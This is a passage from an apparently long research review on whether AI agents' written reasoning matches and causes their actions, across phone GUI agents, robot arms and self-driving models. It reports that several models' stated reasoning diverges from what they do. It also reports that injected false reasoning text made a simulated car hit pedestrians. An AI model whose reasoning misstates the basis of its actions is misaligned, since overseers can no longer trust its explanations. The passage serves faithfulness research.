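All these figures depend on the evaluator. To check it, the researchers sampled 1,800 steps and had two people judge each text. They discarded any step that the two disagreed on or that either found undecidable, leaving 1,431. The evaluator matched the human verdict on 77% to 94% of these, depending on the model and dataset. It would probably have done worse on the discarded steps, which were harder to judge.

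Dong and colleagues consider this accuracy high, but the gaps are small enough for the evaluator's errors to matter. AgentCPM-GUI has a reasoning gap of 8.1% on CAGUI, where the evaluator misjudged 17% of that model's texts in the human check. Text and action were both scored as right on about 83% of steps. If the true share were a little higher and the evaluator wrongly rejected one in ten of the texts on those steps, its errors alone would produce a gap of about this size. One published example of a reasoning gap looks like such an error. The agent wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, then pressed the phone's own back key. The evaluation counts the text as wrong, though either action would normally return to the previous page.

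The evaluator, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, was also one of the models under test. Its developers trained it on Chinese apps, and on CAGUI it chooses the right action 91% of the time, against 61% for GUI-Owl-7B. When it is given GUI-Owl's text and clicks the right spot, it may be using what it learned in training about such screens. Part of GUI-Owl's 21.8% execution gap may therefore exist only because the evaluator is better at using Chinese apps.

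Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, measured whether an agent's actions matched its text without using an answer key. Three judge models each tried 32 times to act on the agent's text. The researchers took each judge's most frequent action, combined the three by vote and compared the result with the agent's action. This method also detects mismatches where both the text and the action are wrong. It flagged GUI-Owl-7B as inconsistent on 2,493 of 10,000 steps. In a sample of 108 flagged steps, 66 had the wrong type of action, 40 had the right type but the wrong target, and 2 had an invalid action.

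Qu and colleagues also tested the vote on 648 steps that people had labelled, half of them consistent. It wrongly flagged 15.7% of the consistent steps and caught 95.4% of the inconsistent ones. With these figures, we can estimate the true rate of inconsistency, p:

0.249 = 0.954 p + 0.157 (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.115

If the labelled steps are typical, GUI-Owl-7B was inconsistent on about 12% of steps, and more than half of the flags were false alarms. Given the statistical uncertainty in the false-alarm rate alone, the share of inconsistent steps could be anywhere from about 6% to 15%.

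The choice of judge matters just as much because, when used alone, the three judges wrongly flagged 18%, 23% and 27% of consistent steps as inconsistent. An agent whose actions all matched its text could therefore appear inconsistent on more than a quarter of its steps.

The way researchers extract the stated decision can have an even larger effect. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied language models playing poker without images. When Wang read each model's decision from an explicit tag, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for one model and 1.4% for another. Extracting the decision from free text raised the figure to between 22% and 26%. A tag makes scoring more reliable, but it doesn't test whether the decision follows from the reasoning before it. Wang found that most of the failures occurred between the reasoning and the decision.

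Some newer work includes safeguards. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first tests candidate judges on expert-labelled examples, uses only those that do well, and reports each judge's accuracy next to the error rate it finds. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scores agreement by fixed rules and gives vague text a neutral score.

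### Agreement and success

GUI-Owl-7B chose the correct action on 73.7% of the steps that Qu and colleagues' judges called consistent and on 18.3% of the rest. Much of this difference follows from the definitions, because when the text implies the correct action, an agent that does something else is nearly always wrong. Confusing screens could also cause both mismatches and failures. The difference therefore doesn't show that the agent would succeed more often if it followed its text.

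In an earlier study, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?*, Zhang, Gao and Xu (2025) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without their reasoning modes. On 500 AndroidControl tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 0.75 percentage points for Gemini and 2.3 for Claude. On AndroidWorld, where the agent operates a live phone system and each action changes the next screen, it raised Claude's completion rate by 4 to 10 points, depending on the set-up, and lowered Gemini's by about 3. Reasoning changed the outcome on more tasks than these averages suggest. In one AndroidControl set-up, Gemini solved 10.2% of tasks only with reasoning and another 8.4% only without it.

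The researchers then read 67 AndroidControl tasks that Claude failed only when it reasoned. In 8.9% of them, the reasoning was right but the response didn't match it. In 47.8%, the agent had chosen a valid action that the benchmark counted as wrong because it differed from the recorded one. The four-outcome method has the same weakness, since it puts valid actions that differ from the recorded one in its two "action wrong" cells.

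Zhang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agents?*, extended the comparison to six pairs of models and again found no consistent benefit from chain-of-thought reasoning. Another model was most accurate with a limit of 128 reasoning tokens, scoring 71.6% compared with 70.3% without reasoning, but most of that gain disappeared at higher limits.

Training an agent to make its actions agree with its stated steps has had mixed effects on success. Hu and colleagues added their agreement score to the reward in standard GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Success rose from 76.8% to 78.3% on screens they had altered so that the agent should back out or stop, but fell from 66.1% to 64.4% on ordinary screens.

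### Agreement by chance

Even with a perfect judge, high agreement may mean little if one action dominates. Suppose a car's text reads "keep going" 90% of the time and "stop" 10% of the time, and the car itself keeps going 90% of the time and stops 10% of the time. If text and motion are completely independent, they still agree in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

or 82% of cases. A breakdown by statement exposes the problem at once, because the car stops 10% of the time after "stop" and equally often after "keep going".

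A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement Pₒ with the agreement Pₑ expected by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

κ is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. In the car example, chance agreement is 82%, so 90% agreement gives a κ of only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Phone data have the same problem when researchers compare only the type of action. Clicks make up 72% of the recorded actions in CAGUI and 54% in AndroidControl. If the stated steps and the policy's actions each had the same mix of types as the recordings but were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree on type 55% of the time in CAGUI and 35% in AndroidControl. Requiring the target to match too removes most of this chance agreement, because two unrelated clicks rarely hit the same button.

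Correcting for chance agreement can change a comparison between models. On CAGUI, text and action were either both right or both wrong on 89.6% of steps for AgentCPM-GUI and 75.4% for GUI-Owl-7B. But AgentCPM-GUI is right so often that its text and action scores would usually match by chance. The kappas, which correct for this, are much closer, at 0.50 and 0.43.

Kappa doesn't show why text and action agree. In the mediation example above, policy A braked mainly because of the scene and policy B mainly because of its text, and both agreed with their text 90% of the time. Both policies have a kappa of 0.8 if half of all scenes contain an obstacle, and 0.59 if one in ten does. Kappa changes with how common obstacles are, but it is always the same for the two policies.

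When a model is sampled repeatedly on the same screenshot and instruction, its traces differ only because of random sampling, so a systematic link between trace and action can't be due to the scene. Qu and colleagues held a trace fixed and sampled the action many times. For most steps, nearly all the samples gave the same decision, whereas the decisions varied more when the models wrote new reasoning each time. This suggests that the trace influences the action, though it doesn't show that the action follows the trace's meaning.

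### When the action is a continuous motion

Unlike a click, the motion of a car or robot arm is continuous, so researchers must first decide which stretch of motion to compare with the text and how large a change counts as a match. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second writes "slow down for the junction", holds its speed for two seconds and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Over a one-second window, the car hasn't slowed, so its action appears not to match the text. After three seconds, its speed is down by 20%, which passes a 10% threshold but fails a 30% one. After five seconds, it is down by 60% and passes both.

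A long measurement window can match an action to the wrong trace. If a car brakes five seconds after the policy says it will, the policy may have written several new traces by then, and the braking may follow from one of those. Net displacement can also miss a step that was carried out. An arm that moves left around a bottle as stated and then returns to where it started has a net displacement of zero. Researchers face the same choices when they compare stated and executed direction in driving. For stated grasps, they must decide whether closing the gripper is enough or the object has to leave the table.

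The threshold also affects the base rates. A high threshold for "slowing" puts most motion in the "keep speed" class, so a policy that habitually writes "continue" will agree with its own motion more often by chance. One can correct for this by pairing each motion with the text from a randomly chosen other step and scoring these mismatched pairs with the same window, threshold and judge. Their average agreement can serve as Pₑ in the kappa formula. If real pairs score hardly better than mismatched ones at every reasonable setting, the agreement comes from the policy's habits and is not evidence that text and motion are linked at individual steps.

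## What happens when a robot's reasoning is edited

Two 2026 studies edited the reasoning text of the same robot policy, DeepThinkVLA, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, renaming the objects in the text reduced the robot's successes by a fifth. In the other, the robot did just as well with inverted claims, gibberish or no text.

### Corrections, mistakes and cut-off reasoning

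In the earliest experiment of this kind, Zawalski and colleagues edited a robot's reasoning to correct its mistakes. They chose three kinds of task on which the robot succeeded only 32% of the time: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up something that isn't yellow. A person could interrupt each attempt once, with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the remark, and the policy then acted on the rewritten text for five steps. With these corrections, the success rate rose to 80%.

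The new text improved the robot's performance, which a random disturbance would rarely do, so its meaning very probably affected the arm's movements. The experiment doesn't show how much the robot normally relies on its text, because the operator chose when to step in and supplied information the robot lacked. Two policies without reasoning improved less when they received the same kind of help, with the operator's remark worked into their instruction. Perhaps reasoning text is a better place for a correction than the instruction, or perhaps a policy trained on long descriptions handles unusual wording better.

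Lin and colleagues, who built OneTwoVLA, noticed that its actions followed its reasoning even when the reasoning was wrong. When the text gave the wrong location for an ingredient, the arm reached there, and when the text named a different object from the one in the instruction, the arm went to that object. A single misreading of the image could have caused both the wrong text and the wrong movement, so these cases only suggest that the text controlled the arm.

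A test with identical objects is more informative. The researchers placed two cubes symmetrically on a table, gave the instruction "Grasp the cube", and kept the layout and the gripper's starting pose the same in every trial. OneTwoVLA took the left cube 9 times and the right cube 11 times, and with two bottles the split was 8 to 12. Its base model, π0, trained on the same demonstrations without reasoning text, always took the object on the right. Since the scene never changed, OneTwoVLA's choice apparently came from random sampling of the words "left" and "right". The arm would follow those words because the model needed them during training to predict the recorded motion, as neither the image nor the instruction revealed which cube the human demonstrator had taken.

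Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, turned the question into a score. Their method speeds up Zawalski and colleagues' design by reusing text from the previous time step and generating the parts of the trace in parallel. To check that this hadn't loosened the link between text and action, they stopped the reasoning after i of its N parts, made the policy act at once, and compared that action Aᵢ with the action A that followed the full text:

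AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test can be applied to a robot by cutting its reasoning off early and comparing the resulting action with the one it takes after the full text. The distance between the two actions is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers, and a large distance means that the text after the cut-off changed the action. On LIBERO, Fast ECoT scored about the same as the original design at most cut-off points. A still faster version, which updates its reasoning in the background, generally scored lower but completed 77.5% of the tasks, compared with 70.3% for the original.

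The score was notably low when the policy wrote no reasoning, although removing all the text should change the action most if the policy depends on it. Duan and colleagues think this is probably because they started from OpenVLA, which acts without reasoning, and the policy seems to have kept that ability. At the other cut-off points, some of the distance may come from the odd format of an unfinished trace. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies policies that can decline to act, suggests how much format can matter. Cutting the reasoning short changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. The distance also doesn't measure the direction of the change, so it can't show whether the missing text would have moved the arm towards the thing it described.

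### Renaming every object

Trinh, Azam and colleagues designed the main experiment in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* so that the edit would push the policy in a particular direction. They used DeepThinkVLA because it writes its reasoning as plain text, which a researcher can replace before the policy acts. The policy writes a new trace every ten simulation steps, then outputs a chunk of ten actions. The ten tasks came from LIBERO-Goal, whose tasks all use the same scene and objects, so the image doesn't show whether the robot should turn on the stove, open a drawer or put the wine bottle on the rack.

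The researchers' edit replaces each object name, wherever it occurs, with another from a fixed list and leaves all other words alone. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied the edit to the instruction, the reasoning trace, both or neither, which gave four conditions. Each condition had 600 attempts, 60 per task, and success always meant reaching the original goal.

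| Condition | Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| B | Correct | The policy's own, with objects renamed | 76.5% |
| C | Objects renamed | Written by the policy from the renamed instruction | 11.5% |
| D | Objects renamed, exactly as in C | Written by the policy from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In Condition D, the researchers run the policy twice for each chunk. First they give it the correct instruction and the current image, keep the text it produces and discard the actions. Then they give it the same image, the wrong instruction and the saved text. The arm carries out the actions from this second run, so the correct goal can affect the arm's movement only through the text.

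After running the other three conditions, Trinh and colleagues wrote down their test for D, which was whether it would beat C. D's success rate was 47.8 percentage points higher than C's (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 63.8), and success rose on all ten tasks. If the text made no difference, each task would be as likely to get worse as better, and the chance of all ten improving would be 1 in 1,024. The gains varied widely. Success rose from 3.3% to 90.0% at turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10.0% at putting the wine bottle on the rack.

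They had also predicted that D would be only 5 to 15 points below A, but the gap was 38.0 points. Under the rules they had set in advance, a gap this large falsified their registered hypothesis that the reasoning trace, not the instruction, determines which object the policy acts on. Without the failed prediction, the gain of 47.8 points could have been mistaken for evidence that the choice of object depends almost entirely on the reasoning text.

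The four conditions fit the mediation analysis described earlier, with the instruction as the cause and the trace as the mediator. The total loss from a corrupted instruction splits into a part that bypasses the trace and a part that passes through it:

A − C = (A − D) + (D − C)

85.8 = 38.0 + 47.8

On this reading, 56% of the effect passes through the text. In condition B, where the instruction is correct, corrupting the text causes a drop of 20.8 points, only 24% of the same total. The share depends on what the researcher holds fixed, as it did for the car that braked only when scene and text both indicated braking. Here a correct instruction seems to make up for a wrong trace better than a correct trace makes up for a wrong instruction. The comparison is rough because the wrong names in B changed from one attempt to the next, while those in D stayed the same for a whole run of a task.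 Trinh and colleagues did not test it for significance because they had calculated that ten tasks would give them only a 39% chance of detecting the difference they expected.

### What the swap leaves uncertain

In A and C, the policy writes its text and acts in one go. In B and D, the researchers paste the text into a fresh input, where the markers that open and close the reasoning appear twice. They checked one moment, where pasting the policy's own text back in changed the first action by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that action's largest movement component (0.092). The doubled markers contain no information about the goal, so they can't explain why the arm went back to the right task in D. But they could have changed the size of that effect and of the 20.8-point loss in B. Pasting the policy's own, unedited text back in for whole episodes and recording the success rate would measure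 this.

The gain from C to D could also have two sources, because D both removes a wrong trace and supplies a correct one. Testing a wrong instruction with an empty trace would separate them. If success rose well above 11.5% in that test, part of the gain would come from removing the misleading plan.

Part of the loss in B may come from the contradiction alone, not from the arm following the new names. The researchers looked at five attempts to turn on the stove in this condition. In the three that succeeded, the edited text named a basket, a moka pot and milk, none of which were in the scene. In the two that failed, the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the arm moved toward it, even though one trace contained the nonsensical step "Turn the knob on the cream cheese". Five attempts at one task can't establish a pattern. But if the pattern is real, the average loss in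 B understates how strongly the text can redirect the arm when the named object is within reach, because most names on the list belong to objects from other scenes.

### Inverting one claim at a time

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) edited the same policy's reasoning differently. They sorted its claims into four types and inverted one type at a time, changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding", for example, or "grasp" to "release". They also tested the policy with correct reasoning, gibberish and no reasoning. Every version ran on the same 100 episodes, always with the correct instruction.

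| Reasoning given to the policy | Success | Gripper commands that differ from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% | 0% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Grasp state inverted | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object identity inverted | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims inverted | 88% | 24.2% |
| Action choice inverted | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, and the intervals rule out effects of more than about 10 points in either direction. The edits also did not detectably change how far the gripper moved towards the target object. The largest average change was 1.3 millimetres.

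The gripper commands did change, so the text has some effect on the policy. But gibberish changed 22.2% of them. If we treat that as the effect of disruption alone, much as *Why2Speak* does with filler, inverting the grasp state adds only 4.5 points. Inverting the action choice, which should matter most to a gripper, had an effect 3.4 points smaller than gibberish. Even these figures probably overstate the direct effect of an edit. Once an edit has moved the arm slightly, its position differs between the two runs, and later commands can differ simply because one arm arrives sooner.

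### Can one chunk of motion settle whether a grasp followed the text?

Karnik and colleagues also checked what the policy did after unedited reasoning. They searched the reasoning traces for words about grasping and releasing, and found an intent to do one or the other in 81% of them. For each of these, they compared the width between the gripper's fingers before the trace with the width during the next chunk of ten actions, and counted any change of more than 2 millimetres as movement. The gripper moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time and in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time. In the other 76.1% of cases, it didn't move.

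A robot that always did what its reasoning described could also score about 9.0%. For example, an arm might need nine chunks to reach a bowl and close its gripper in the tenth, with all ten traces reading "grasp the bowl". This measure would count one intent as followed and nine as having no effect, even though the robot did exactly what the text described. Attempts in this evaluation could last for 22 to 62 chunks, depending on the suite, and a gripper needs to open or close only a few times in each. Since four out of five traces contained an intent, most intents were bound to have no gripper movement after them. The 76.1% is therefore very weak evidence about whether the text affects the robot's actions.

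Movements that contradict the text are harder to explain. When the text called for a release, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%. Some of the closures may be correct, since a keyword search could also match a plan to grasp a bowl and release it over a plate, which requires closing first. But in the chunks where the gripper moved, it moved in the stated direction only 37.5% of the time. If the text controlled the gripper, that figure should be much higher. A fairer test would follow each intent until the gripper next moves or the plan disappears from the text, then compare the result with intents taken at random from other steps.

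Karnik and colleagues then used TRUST, a method that steers the text towards correct claims while the policy is writing it. Matching movements rose to 14.0% and contrary ones fell to 10.4%, but the gripper moved about as often as before and overall task success stayed at about 78%. This would be expected if the text had become a better description of what the gripper was going to do anyway. Steering changed the outcome of 145 of the 1,509 episodes, with 77 going from success to failure and 68 from failure to success.

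### Why the two studies differ

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Karnik and colleagues never changed the instruction. Their results should be compared with the 20.8-point drop that Trinh and colleagues found in B, not with the much larger effect of a good trace on a bad instruction. A correct instruction states the goal in full, even when the policy receives gibberish or no reasoning. This resembles Zhao and colleagues' "or" case, in which either of two inputs is enough, so a success rate of 91% without reasoning is compatible with both studies.

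The choice of tasks explains much of the remaining difference. Before the main experiment, Trinh and colleagues tried renaming objects in the text on all four LIBERO suites, in a slightly different software set-up. The loss was 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but only 6.2 on the Spatial suite, 4.7 on the Long suite and 3.2 on the Object suite. Every task in the Spatial suite is to put a bowl on a plate, and language is needed only to identify which of two identical bowls to use. In the Long suite, eight of the nine scenes have just one task each, so a policy can identify the task there from the scene alone. Karnik and colleagues evaluated the policy on LIBERO-Plus, with roughly equal numbers of episodes from the four suites. If their 100 episodes had the same mix, the expected loss from renaming objects would be the average of the four figures, or about 8 points instead of 20.

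That is small enough for sample size to matter. For inverted object identity, Karnik and colleagues' interval runs from a 5-point loss to a 7-point gain, so an 8-point loss lies just outside it. All seven replacements also did slightly better than the original text. The policy's own reasoning may do a little harm, or the original run may have been unlucky, which would make every replacement look better than it is. If the true baseline were three points higher, an 8-point loss would fall inside the interval. A small sample can't explain the whole conflict, though, because a 20-point loss across all the tasks would have shown up clearly.

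The kind of edit also matters. Trinh and colleagues renamed every object at every step, whereas Karnik and colleagues changed one type of claim and left a chunk unchanged if its trace contained no such claim. A trace with an inverted grasp state, for example, still named the right object and the right next move. Trinh and colleagues also tested other corruptions, including shuffled sentences, reversed direction words and random tokens, but none did as much damage as renaming the objects. Karnik and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that the policy was sensitive to object names but not to word-level coherence, spatial terms or step order. The two studies therefore agree about gibberish and spatial errors and conflict only over object names, where the mix of tasks and the small sample already explain most of the gap.

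The two studies may have used different checkpoints (saved versions of the model), but there is little evidence that this explains their different results. Karnik and colleagues used the version trained with reinforcement learning, while Trinh and colleagues say only that they used the released checkpoint. Yin and colleagues, who built DeepThinkVLA, argue that reinforcement learning makes the text matter more to the action. If so, and if Trinh and colleagues used a version without it, they should have found the weaker effect, but they found the stronger one.

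The effect of editing a robot's reasoning varies greatly between policies. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which GraspVLA, another robot policy, received an instruction for one task and reasoning for another. It completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the task in the instruction. Lin and colleagues found that wrong reasoning cut one driving model's navigation score from 72.14% to 11.84%. We can therefore infer little about robots in general from either result for DeepThinkVLA.

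For DeepThinkVLA, the data favour the explanations based on the tasks and the kind of edit. The policy seems to use its text mainly to choose which object to act on when the scene leaves that open, and it seems to time its gripper largely without the text. The evidence about the gripper is weaker because it depends on a short window and a keyword search. Researchers could test both parts by making the two kinds of edit to one checkpoint's reasoning on LIBERO-Goal, using only the names of objects in the scene, and counting how often the arm goes to the object named in the text.

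## What happens when a driving model's reasoning is edited

Most of the robot experiments counted successes and failures, but a driving model outputs a path, so researchers can measure in metres how far an edit to its reasoning moves that path. Manalu and colleagues did this with AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. On average, changing the meaning of the text moved the path at most a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. The models whose paths moved most when the meaning changed were not the ones whose motion best matched their text.

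### Five edits, a paraphrase and a blank camera

The researchers let each model write its own reasoning, replaced the text, and computed the path again from the same images with the same random seed. They used five edits:

- Delete: remove the text.
- Filler: replace the text with dots and line breaks of the same token length.
- Mistake: have a language model rewrite the decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right" (a nudge is a small sideways shift, usually to pass an obstacle).
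- Negate: reverse the decision with a fixed template, for instance from stopping for a pedestrian to carrying on because the path is clear.
- Swap: insert the decision sentence from another scene.

A model might react to any change of wording, so they also tested a paraphrase of each text and subtracted its effect. With D as the average distance between two paths (ADE), the effect of an edit T is

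Δ = D(path after T, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

A Δ of zero means the edit moved the path no further than a rewording did. For scale, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the camera images, and the table gives Δ as a percentage of that distance. The table covers 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of real driving.

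| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Blanking effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 3.28 m |

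Deleting the reasoning text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. The opposite was true of Alpamayo-1.5, where all three changes of meaning had a clear effect on the path but deleting the text had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it. This makes sense if the model can choose a manoeuvre from the images alone but is also influenced by a decision stated in the text. Only the Mistake edit strongly affected Alpamayo-R1, perhaps because that edit keeps the objects of the actual scene and the model's usual style.

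The comparison between models isn't quite fair, because the three edits that changed the meaning covered different amounts of text. For the Alpamayo models, they replaced the whole one-sentence trace. For AutoVLA, they changed only the part that explains the action, and for ORION, only the justification that follows the recommended action. ORION's original recommendation therefore stayed in place, and other parts of AutoVLA's trace may still have indicated the original manoeuvre. This could partly explain why changing the meaning seemed to have little effect on these two models' actions.

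The percentages also mix manoeuvres of very different sizes. Suppose an edit makes a car travelling at 5 metres per second brake at 2 metres per second squared instead of continuing at the same speed. Over 6.4 seconds, the two paths are on average 10.6 metres apart. Changing a one-metre nudge to the left into one to the right separates the paths by at most two metres. The average of 0.64 metres for Alpamayo-1.5 under Mistake could therefore mean that the model followed many edits to sideways movements or only a few edits that called for a stop. Since a distance has no sign, it also doesn't show whether the car moved in the direction the new text described.

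### Erasing the object that the text names

Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene and let the models write new reasoning. They took the object a model had given as the reason for its manoeuvre, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from every camera view. They compared three erasing tools and chose ObjectClear, which also removes shadows and reflections. Human raters scored it 4.61 out of 5. The experiment covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

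The new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present, so the text was grounded in the image in this narrow sense. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 originally generated reasoning for nudging right around a stopped truck. With an altered image, it generated reasoning for nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same.

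Cases like this are more informative than those in which the text and path both change, because the image could cause both changes. But Manalu and colleagues don't report how often the text and path didn't match, or how far the erasures moved the paths, so the test shows only that such mismatches occur.

### Stated direction and actual direction

Manalu and colleagues compared the direction given in the unedited reasoning with the side where the path ended. They used only scenes where the model had committed to left or right.

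| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Distance between the median endpoints of "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Both Alpamayo results are what one would expect from tossing a coin. ORION committed itself to a direction too rarely to be scored.

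Together, the edits and these figures show that, in these two models, agreement between text and path doesn't indicate how much the path depends on the text's content. AutoVLA's path nearly always matches its text but hardly changes when its decision is replaced with one from another scene. Alpamayo-1.5's path changes with the meaning of its text, even though the direction stated there doesn't predict where the path ends up. The edits therefore give more support for treating Alpamayo-1.5's text as the reason for its actions, although agreement alone would favor AutoVLA's.

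AutoVLA's stated directions and its actions may agree so often because the model also receives a driving instruction. An instruction such as "turn left" could produce both the sentence and the turn. The median endpoints were seven metres apart, which suggests that many of these manoeuvres were real turns. Real turns are much easier to match with a stated direction than a slight shift to one side.

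### Does the road decide where the path ends?

The low Alpamayo scores may have an innocent explanation. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the model card for this version, the path covers 6.4 seconds and its coordinates are relative to the car. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 64 metres. On a bend of radius R, simply staying in lane shifts the endpoint sideways by about

64² / (2R)

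A gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres moves the car 4.1 metres to the left. A car that nudges one metre to the right, as its text says, would still end up about three metres to the left, and Manalu and colleagues would count it as contradicting its text. At this speed, any left-hand bend with a radius below about two kilometres would outweigh a one-metre nudge to the right. Manalu and colleagues describe no correction for the shape of the road.

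Bends in the road probably don't explain the whole result. If left-hand and right-hand bends are equally common in both groups, they scatter the endpoints but don't remove the difference between the groups. If the car moved one metre in the direction given by the edited reasoning, the two medians should still be about two metres apart, but the actual distances are 0.01 and 0.27 metres. This argument isn't conclusive, because medians of widely scattered endpoints are imprecise in samples of this size.

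A car that moves left around a parked van may also be back in its lane when the path ends, so the endpoint doesn't show the manoeuvre. Together with bends in the road, this could produce chance-level scores and nearly identical medians even if the model always followed its reasoning.

Some mismatches between reasoning and action do seem to be real. *Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment*, a report by a user called dedarrow, says that in simulation the Alpamayo-R1 model often wrote that it would nudge left past a parked car, then curved right and collided. The report gives no counts, but a collision isn't an artefact of endpoint scoring.

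The existing data could probably answer this question. The Mistake edit sometimes changes "nudge left" to "nudge right" in the same scene, and both resulting paths follow the same road. Subtracting one path from the other would remove the road's curve, and measuring the sideways difference where it is largest would also detect a nudge that ends early. Manalu and colleagues published only the unsigned distance between such paths, which doesn't show which path is further left.

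### False warnings on an empty road

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber measured the direction of the change in CARLA, a driving simulator, on roads with no traffic or obstacles. As a check, they first pasted each model's own text back in. ORION's path stayed the same to within two millimetres, and the Alpamayo models' paths stayed exactly the same. They then replaced the entire trace, including ORION's recommended action.

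Editing ORION's reasoning text changed its driving, but in ways unrelated to the text's meaning. When the text contained a warning that a pedestrian was blocking the lane and an instruction to stop, the car drove faster, averaging 8.17 metres per second instead of 6.45. A text with a recommendation to keep speed, which ORION had once produced before braking, shortened the predicted path by 0.44 metres at three seconds. With its words shuffled, the same text shortened the path by 0.43 metres. Replacing the text with the word "depicts", repeated to the same length, nearly doubled the effect.

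ORION nevertheless had the best agreement of the three models tested. Its speed matched its text in 74% to 100% of cases across different distances from a pedestrian, car, light or sign. Since rewriting the whole trace didn't produce the stated action, the partial edits in Manalu and colleagues' experiment can't be the only reason ORION's actions didn't respond to changes in the meaning of its reasoning. Nobody has yet run the equivalent check on AutoVLA.

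Alpamayo-1.5 changed its path in the direction that the edited text implied. Over a two-second horizon on the urban road, a false report of a stationary car shortened the path by 0.39 metres, a false report of a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. A shift of 0.39 metres equals a steady deceleration of only about 0.2 metres per second squared, far short of the stop that the text called for. The effect grew when the car followed each new path with the same false report in place at every step, leaving it 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds.

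On a suburban road, Alpamayo-1.5 didn't finish any of its four attempts because it kept getting stuck after writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When it was given text telling it to accelerate because the road was clear, it finished every time.

The researchers then placed real obstacles in the simulation and inserted the same claim that the road was clear. Without the false text, the model stopped for every obstacle. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four out of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four, but it always stopped when a stationary car filled the lane. The text therefore seems to have more influence when the hazard is less conspicuous in the image, though four trials per obstacle are too few to establish how conspicuous a hazard must be for the model to stop despite the text.

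Both Alpamayo models learned to drive from real footage, which looks different from CARLA's images. A model that gets less from the images may rely more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit.

They also found low agreement for the Alpamayo models, as little as 13% when Alpamayo-1.5 was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car. They attribute this to the car slowing early, so that it is already crawling while the text still calls for braking. The scoring may also contribute. A target speed up to 10% above the current speed counted as both maintaining speed and accelerating, and one up to 10% below counted as both maintaining speed and slowing. Between 2 and 4 metres per second, all but one of more than 4,500 Alpamayo results fell within these margins, whatever the text called for. Whether such a result agreed with a call to accelerate or brake depended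 only on whether the target speed was slightly above or slightly below the current speed. For a car travelling at 3 metres per second, the difference was at most 0.3 metres per second, and noise could easily reverse its direction. Alpamayo's low agreement in speed, like its low agreement in direction, may therefore be partly due to how agreement was measured. The finding that ORION's actions agree closely with its text but don't respond to the text's meaning is better established.

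### What changed between Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5

Both studies attribute the difference between the two Alpamayo models largely to reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's paper on Alpamayo-R1 describes reinforcement learning that includes a reward for consistency between text and action, but the version that outside researchers can download has had only supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA has since renamed that version Alpamayo 1, according to its model card, *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025). The results for "Alpamayo-R1" in these tests are therefore for a model trained without the consistency reward.

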